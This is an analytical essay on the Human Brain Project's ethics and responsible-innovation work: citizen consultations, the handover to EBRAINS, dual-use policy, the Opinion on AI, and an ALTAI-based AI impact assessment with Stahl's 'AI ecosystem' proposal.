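The Danish Board of Technology Foundation ran its last public engagement exercise for the HBP from autumn 2021 to summer 2022. It took place in Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Spain and England, and dealt with "disease signatures", patterns in data that might identify a brain disorder. The organisers had learned from earlier rounds that scientists were more likely to use the results if they had helped produce them, so they chose the topic with HBP researchers and brought experts into some of the discussions.

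Some citizens met in small groups of friends, relatives or colleagues, watched short videos about the ethical issues, and followed prepared questions on a digital platform that took the place of a moderator. Others attended a one-day workshop. They spent the morning among themselves and then developed their ideas with experts, who were kept out at first so that they would not influence the citizens' first opinions. Since the small groups organised themselves, their members were probably more interested in the subject than most Europeans.

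The participants wanted an independent European board to oversee and control data collection and sharing. They also asked for consent forms that ordinary people can understand, plain reports of what brain research has found, more research on prevention, and more money for neglected brain diseases and non-profit research.

These requests are sensible, and some concern matters that the HBP could influence, but it is hard to find out what happened next. Stahl and colleagues had already admitted struggling to follow recommendations from earlier exercises as these passed between partners and working groups. Attendance figures are therefore little evidence of influence. They are no answer to Maasen's point about public discourse either, since 3,300 people in seven years is a very small part of the European public.

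### Responsibility by design

The team knew that its funding would end with the project. To make RRI outlast that funding, it proposed "responsibility by design", which means building RRI into the structures and technology that a project leaves behind. In 2012 the consultancy Technopolis and the German research organisation Fraunhofer had already written that research should be "responsible by design" from the beginning.

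Data governance is an example of how this can work. Eke explains in Bitsch's anthology that EBRAINS builds ethical and legal requirements into each stage of its data processing, with technical measures such as encryption and pseudonymisation. Scientists who share a dataset have to go through these stages even if they have little interest in ethics.

Foresight and public debate are harder to build into an infrastructure than compliance checks. Software can block an upload that lacks a consent form, but it cannot make a scientist think seriously about misuse. Stahl and colleagues expected EBRAINS to find it easier to keep what the law required than foresight and engagement, especially once national governments were paying and could set their own priorities. If so, responsibility by design could preserve the bias towards compliance that the team had complained about.

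In the more ambitious part of their proposal, Stahl and colleagues want anticipation, reflection and engagement to be part of deciding whether to launch a large project at all, and they want funders and universities to change as well. They observe that RRI usually starts after the main decisions, when it can only legitimise a project or make minor changes to it. The HBP could not test this proposal because the Commission had chosen the project before the ethics team began work. Stahl and colleagues concede that even the modest version is difficult to evaluate, because its effects appear only after RRI funding ends.

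### A toolkit without a home

The team also made a toolkit for the scientists who would use EBRAINS. It covered public engagement, data governance, neuroethics, and equality and diversity. For each topic, users read a short introduction and watch a video in which a researcher of the future faces a dilemma, such as how to protect people's data without holding back a discovery. They then take a quiz with no wrong answers, because its purpose is to make them think about their own habits. Some contributors withdrew during development because they found the common format too narrow and too general.

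In March 2023, six months before the HBP ended, Stahl and Bitsch reported that there was still no clear agreement to put the toolkit on the EBRAINS website. The team had tried to present it as one of the "services" that EBRAINS offers, but EBRAINS wanted to list only technical ones. EBRAINS was also still taking shape as a group of national nodes, mostly funded by their own countries, that would decide together what to provide. Nobody had yet committed the money or staff to keep the toolkit up to date. The toolkit went online at an address belonging to the Danish Board of Technology.

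The compliance system fared better. Knight wrote in the same month that EBRAINS had successfully implemented the HBP's compliance process. EBRAINS therefore took over the part of the programme it needed to handle data lawfully, but the work of inviting scientists to reflect still had no host.

A hosting agreement would not have guaranteed that people read the toolkit. Stahl and Bitsch inferred from the poor turnout at training that few people would use it voluntarily. EBRAINS could make it compulsory, but this might drive users away. Stahl and Bitsch also reviewed nine other RRI toolkits and knew of no figures on how often people used them. This is a reason to doubt that toolkits in general preserve RRI.

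Money was part of the problem, because the Commission had changed course. Its funding call for turning the HBP into a permanent infrastructure did not mention RRI, so EBRAINS could spend very little of the grant on it. Stahl and Bitsch also found the term much less visible in Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that followed Horizon 2020, although gender equality and research ethics remained prominent. This was one reason the team left "RRI" out of the toolkit's name. Von Schomberg was more hopeful about Horizon Europe's "missions", which promise to involve citizens and other interested groups in designing research, but he too saw little sign that the EU was using the RRI expertise it had paid for over the previous decade.

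### What EBRAINS has kept

From 2021, a task force chaired by the chief executive of EBRAINS prepared the handover. It wrote an Ethics and Society Vision, which the EBRAINS board adopted, and helped outline a permanent Ethics and Society Committee. The committee was in place by May 2024, when EBRAINS (2024) published a list of its members. Its chair is the French neuroscientist Hervé Chneiweiss, according to EBRAINS's *List of Speakers* (2026) for its 2025 summit.

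By May 2025 the committee had eight members (EBRAINS, 2025). One of them, Inga Ulnicane, had worked in the HBP's ethics team. Another, the Canadian neuroethicist Judy Illes, had written for Bitsch's anthology as chair of the International Brain Initiative, a network of the world's large brain projects. In March 2026 the committee and that network's neuroethics group produced *Mind Your Mind*, a guide for the public on protecting their brain data, which is listed on the network's *Neuroethics Working Group* page.

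Other parts of the programme also survive. EBRAINS's *Ethics & Society* page offers online training in RRI, data governance and neuroethics, along with a gender equality plan. The Danish Board of Technology, which organised the HBP's public engagement, was a full member of the association in June 2024, according to a membership list from EBRAINS (2024). Membership does not by itself fund consultation with citizens.

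A committee of eight people is more than seemed likely in early 2023, but much smaller than a programme with about 4.5% of a flagship's budget. In 2021–22, citizens had asked for a board that could oversee and control the use of data, whereas the task force planned a committee that would guide and advise EBRAINS, much as the Ethics Advisory Board had advised the HBP.

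## How did the project handle military uses and AI, and what has Stahl proposed since?

For most of the project, no rule required the ethics team to address military uses or AI. EU law confined the HBP to civil applications, so there was no military research to supervise, and the ethics rules of Horizon 2020 did not cover AI. The team took up both subjects anyway, and its work on them is a good test of whether it could get beyond the compliance work that dominated the rest of the programme.

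### The laundry list and the ethics map

The team first had to decide which ethical problems to expect. An early proposal was to list every substantive issue the research might raise and work out a position on each. Members called this the "laundry list" and argued about it for a long time. Stahl recalls in Bitsch's anthology that they eventually rejected it because the number of possible future issues may be infinite, and a team that tried to cover them all could devote almost no effort to each.

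Dropping the list left the team with procedures (foresight, public engagement, philosophical reflection and work with scientists) but no guide to which issues to apply them to. The EU's ethics reviewers kept asking about this, so the team drew an "ethics map", which Stahl and two colleagues published in 2016.

The map arranged issues along two axes, one for how far formal rules already governed them and one for whether they had more to do with specific outcomes or with processes. By this logic, data protection would go towards the regulated end of the first axis, because detailed law covers it, and conscious machines towards the unregulated end. On the second axis, a harmful use of a finding would count as an outcome, and a project's dealings with outside partners as a process.

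When Stahl returned to the map in 2023, he found all its categories still relevant, although animal research had become less important. His main example of a topic the team had missed early on was the ethics of AI. He nevertheless argued that new issues are rarely completely new, and he proposed bringing back the laundry list. He now thought that a team could take most of the list from earlier research rather than invent it.

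AI fits this argument better than his admission suggests. Stahl cites a 2017 study in which he and two colleagues identified the ethical issues of new information technologies, including unfair distribution of benefits, surveillance, changes to work and the market dominance of large technology companies. *Assessing the ethical and social concerns of artificial intelligence in neuroinformatics research* (Stahl and Leach, 2022) also describes all four as concerns about AI. HBP ethicists and robotics researchers reached a similar view of neurorobotics, which uses brain models to control robots. According to *Ethical and Social Aspects of Neurorobotics* (Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues, 2020), most of its ethical issues also arise elsewhere but are configured differently in neurorobotics.

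The match is less impressive than it looks, however, because headings as broad as "surveillance" fit almost any digital technology. A team can't use them to predict when an issue will become urgent or which of a hundred research tasks will raise it.

The team had probably not missed AI either. Ulnicane, Mahfoud and Salles (2023), in *Experimentation, learning, and dialogue*, name AI among the topics on the map. They add that the team could not work on everything at once and chose four or five topics for joint research, starting with data protection and dual use. Unless they mean a later version of the map, the team anticipated AI but gave it lower priority. In 2018, halfway through the project, Stahl co-wrote a paper on the dangers of AI. A long list of issues would not have helped much, because the difficulty lay in ranking them.

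### The Foresight Lab

The Foresight Lab was responsible for looking further ahead. Its members had earlier done similar work on synthetic biology. They used ordinary social science methods to study the views and plans of interested groups. They also used systematic techniques such as scenario planning and horizon scanning, the search for early signs of change.

The lab had to adapt these methods to a limited budget. For a seminar on the future of medicine in October 2014, its members wrote short fiction set in the near future to start the discussion, and they kept using fiction in later workshops. Some of them also wrote science fiction about their own experience as social scientists in the HBP, because they felt that academic writing could not capture it.

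The lab produced foresight reports on medicine and neuroscience in 2015 and on computing and robotics in 2016. It found that people broadly supported the use of their data in medical research, but less so if the benefits would be privately owned. Its later work on AI in medicine examined trust between doctors and the researchers who build tools for them. That trust usually depended on openness about the data and the algorithm's logic, and on involving doctors early so that developers could learn from their experience with patients.

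*Accompanying technology development in the Human Brain Project* (Aicardi, Fothergill and colleagues, 2018), which Stahl co-wrote, came out of cooperation between the lab and ethics management. It discusses existential risk from general AI, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, and the nearer harm and disruption that specialised AI might cause. Stahl and his co-authors thought both were relevant to the project because the HBP could contribute significantly to the development of AI.

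They said the HBP would approach existential risk through the same processes as its other ethical questions, rather than through a separate system. These processes were foresight, discussions among researchers, and ethics management. They offered this experience, with its limitations, as evidence for policy makers and other groups facing the same questions.

This is a reasonable account of what one project can do, but that is a weak safeguard against a danger of that size. Discussion may persuade scientists to change direction, but the ethics team had no general power to stop them. A project can also govern only its own contribution. The most capable general systems came from companies that trained large language models, and the HBP's procedures did not apply to them.

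### Military and other worrying uses

"Dual use" traditionally means that a technology has both civil and military applications. The HBP's funding rules relied on the distinction between civil and military use. The Foresight Lab found this distinction inadequate because military and civil bodies may fund the same research, armed forces use some technology for civilian purposes, and people disagree about what counts as misuse.

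A rule that keeps the HBP's researchers out of military work doesn't restrict anyone who later downloads the tools they made. Aicardi, Akintoye and colleagues point out that the project's neurorobotics software, for example, was open, customisable and suited to automation.

The ethics team began work on a broader approach in 2015 and published its Opinion in 2018. The Opinion defines "dual use of concern" as neuroscience and brain-inspired computing for political, security, intelligence or military use, if the work could threaten people's peace, health, safety or well-being. The definition also covers work done "without responsible regard to such potential uses". Examples include enhancing soldiers, manipulating emotions and building autonomous weapons.

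The clause about responsible regard makes carelessness a concern in itself. This suits basic research, where a harmful use may be decades away, but makes the definition hard to apply. The team accepted that people would keep debating which research the definition covers.

The preparation included reports, webinars, a citizen consultation and two workshops, in 2017 and 2018, with laboratories whose research seemed likely to raise such concerns. The organisers kept the groups to about 20 people and worked mainly with doctoral students and early-career researchers, who did most of the laboratory work. Participants received a draft of the Opinion beforehand and discussed scenarios that ethicists and laboratory members had prepared together. The scientists had suggested making the scenarios resemble science fiction. They were close enough to the participants' research to provoke a reaction, but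 distant enough for participants to criticise freely. The discussions stayed confidential.

Ulnicane and colleagues report that the teams involved then changed how they described the possible effects of their work in the rapporteurs' yearly review. Better reporting is a small result, but it is more specific than most of the evidence for the ethics programme. The workshops also led to recommendations that laboratories discuss ethical concerns every year and that universities teach RRI to master's and doctoral students. The workshops took too much time to run in all of the HBP's more than 100 laboratories.

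### The Dual Use Working Group

The Opinion recommended continuous scrutiny of brain research and more teaching about its possible misuse. To carry out these recommendations, the HBP's Directorate set up a project-wide Dual Use Working Group in December 2018. Most of its members were ethics rapporteurs. They added dual use to the issues covered in their one-pagers, wrote a shared document of definitions and questions, and used the group's meetings to raise concerns in confidence.

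About 15 people usually attended these meetings, held online every two months for about an hour. That is about six hours a year for a project of 500 researchers. Ulnicane and colleagues say the group chose a "light" approach because rapporteurs already had many duties, and they concede that this could limit how deeply members engaged with the subject.

The group refused requests for a checklist and let rapporteurs find their own methods. Some sent a survey to their colleagues, who often took "dual use" to mean military use and replied that there was none. Other researchers said that any misuse was very remote, or that anything can be misused. Both replies may be true of basic research, but neither helps a project decide what to do.

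Some people in the HBP questioned whether military uses were relevant to the project. Their doubts are understandable, since the project could not do military work and many scientists associated ethics with approvals and reports. Ulnicane and colleagues suggest that researchers may also have feared how such discussions would affect the future of their research. This conflict of interest is awkward for a system that depends on scientists to report concerns about their own work.

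Outsiders were more welcoming. Marcello Ienca and two colleagues, who study the ethics of neurotechnology, called an HBP webinar on dual use "a first promising step" towards raising awareness. Another EU-funded project asked the working group for training and advice. But Ulnicane and colleagues, who all worked in the ethics programme, describe no research that the working group stopped or redirected.

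### The Opinion on AI

The team began its Opinion on AI in 2019, with help from AI researchers in the project. In March of that year, experts in law, ethics, economics and other fields met in Copenhagen to discuss how AI could be good for society. DataEthics' *AI recommendations from the Human Brain Project* lists some of their proposals, including an AI ombudsperson, online anonymity by default, and labels for AI that an agency would check. The Danish Board of Technology's *AI 360* describes a workshop in Copenhagen, apparently the same one, whose experts saw no adequate solution by 2025 to the effects of AI on social cohesion and inclusion.

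The Human Brain Project's *Opinion on Trust and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* appeared in March 2021. It was meant to draw lessons for the project from the wider debate about AI and to find areas where the project could contribute. Achim Rosemann writes in Bitsch's anthology that the Opinion covers commercialisation, misuse, premature applications, threats to democratic rights, and gender equality and diversity, among other subjects.

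The Opinion's six recommendations to the HBP are meant to guide its research, teaching and awareness-raising on AI. The last three set out a research agenda on the ethical and social problems that arise when the HBP commercialises its AI results, transfers technology abroad, or works with companies and research organisations in Europe and overseas. The team followed this up with interviews, a survey of the project's AI researchers, and the November 2022 workshop on technology transfer, whose recommendations went to HBP researchers and EBRAINS.

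The Opinion on dual use therefore led to a standing group with a mandate from the Directorate, while the one on AI led mainly to more research and advice. Timing probably explains some of the difference, since the AI Opinion came out only two and a half years before the project ended. The team had intended to follow every Opinion with an action plan, but in a catalogue of its ethics publications, the Human Brain Project (2021) lists one only for the Opinion on data protection.

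### Testing an AI impact assessment

After an ethics review in January 2021, the Commission also required the HBP to report how the AI it used or developed met the EU's criteria for trustworthiness. Stahl and his colleague Tonii Leach wrote the report, basing it on the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of questions for developers written by an expert group the Commission had appointed. ALTAI covers seven requirements, including human oversight, safety, privacy, transparency and fairness.

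Nobody had an overview of the project's AI work, so an online survey was sent to all its tasks in October 2021. It received 129 responses, from 97 of the 114 tasks. Stahl and Leach analyse 115 of these responses in the article that followed. Forty respondents used or developed AI, and 14 of them considered their system "significant", meaning it was designed to interact with people in ways that could affect them or society. Only these 14 were asked the ethical questions.

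| Could the system involve this problem? | "Yes" answers out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Damage from faults, attacks or misuse | 8 |
| Harm from low accuracy | 8 |
| Malicious or inappropriate use | 6 |
| Effects on people's work | 6 |
| Training data with bias or too little diversity | 4 |
| Discriminatory results | 3 |
| Effects on privacy and similar rights | 2 |

The written answers resemble those the Dual Use Working Group received. One respondent thought the system "too far from an end-product" to worry about whether disabled people could use it. Another wrote that "literally anything can be used for malicious purposes". Four of the 14 said that no ethical mechanisms supported the development of their system, although the HBP's rapporteurs, ethics registry and advisory board had existed for years by then.

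Stahl and Leach acknowledge that fourteen people are too few for statistical conclusions, and that they answered alone, whereas ALTAI recommends assessment by a team from several disciplines. The survey's filter was a more serious weakness. It asked AI researchers what their systems were designed to do, and removed 26 of the 40 before they saw any question about misuse. But the 2018 Opinion was largely about uses that designers do not intend.

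They also found faults in ALTAI. It requires researchers to predict consequences that nobody can know at an early stage, so researchers may worry about everything or nothing, depending on how conscientious or busy they are. It is much better at identifying problems than at showing whether a solution is good enough. It also treats AI as an ethical issue, which they call a category mistake, because AI is a family of techniques and the ethical issues are matters such as discrimination. HBP scientists had to decide whether their work counted as AI before they could consider whether it might harm anyone.

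### AI as an ecosystem

As a remedy, Stahl proposes thinking of AI as an "ecosystem", or a set of connected ecosystems, in which technology, people, organisations and rules affect one another. In this view, responsibility for AI extends well beyond its developers. Laws on data protection, liability and competition influence how people build and use AI, as do technical standards, professional bodies, public purchasing and companies' own risk management. An impact assessment is one measure among these, and other measures may catch problems that it misses.

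Stahl and Leach make three practical suggestions:

- The term "AI" should cover every digital technology that can collect or process data and use them to act on the world, including connected household devices and quantum computing.
- Lawmakers, professional bodies and companies should link impact assessments to later steps, such as the choice of a development method.
- Official "gatekeeper" organisations should collect experience of which assessments and solutions work. These could be regulators, like today's data protection authorities, or research institutes such as the Alan Turing Institute in Britain.

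The proposed gatekeepers would in some ways resemble the labelling agency that the Copenhagen experts wanted in 2019, though their main task would be to gather and share knowledge. They would also meet a need that the HBP survey had exposed, since Stahl and Leach had no central place to compare their experience of ALTAI with that of other projects.

The impact assessment is the part of this work most closely tied to the HBP, because all its evidence came from the project. The ecosystem idea has a looser connection because it is meant for AI in general. Stahl had already written about it in a 2021 article on the ethics of digital ecosystems, which the HBP's catalogue lists among the project's publications.

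The survey gives only limited support to the larger idea, because it shows that a questionnaire is not enough but not that a network of linked measures would do better. Each participant in an ecosystem may also expect somebody else to deal with a problem. Some HBP respondents already did this, leaving the risks to the clinicians or other users of their systems. The theory of meta-responsibility had the same weakness.

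The suggestion to widen the meaning of "AI" is the least convincing. It would spare scientists some arguments about definitions, but a term that covers most of modern computing would do little to help a regulator decide what to examine first. If the real issues are harms such as discrimination, as Stahl and Leach argue, it would be simpler to write the rules about those harms. The gatekeepers' role also needs to be defined more clearly, because a data protection authority can investigate and fine an organisation, while a research institute can only advise it.

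In September 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which advises the Commission, argued that protecting individuals' data is not enough when systems combine AI with neurotechnology. In the Ethics Advice Mechanism's statement *Governing neuro-AI*, the group called for policy across many areas of regulation to address "infrastructures" as a whole, meaning the devices, data, models, cloud services, business practices and institutions that turn brain data into applications. This is close to Stahl's view of ecosystems, but it covers a much narrower class of technology, which should make it easier to turn into rules.

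The group agrees less with Stahl on whether new technology brings new problems. It holds that neuro-AI differs fundamentally from conventional digital systems because it could infer a person's mental state and adjust its influence through continuous feedback, though it acknowledges that many of these capabilities are still unevenly developed. A list of problems based on older technology would include privacy and manipulation, but would probably omit the possibility that a single device might read a person's reaction and respond to it from moment to moment.
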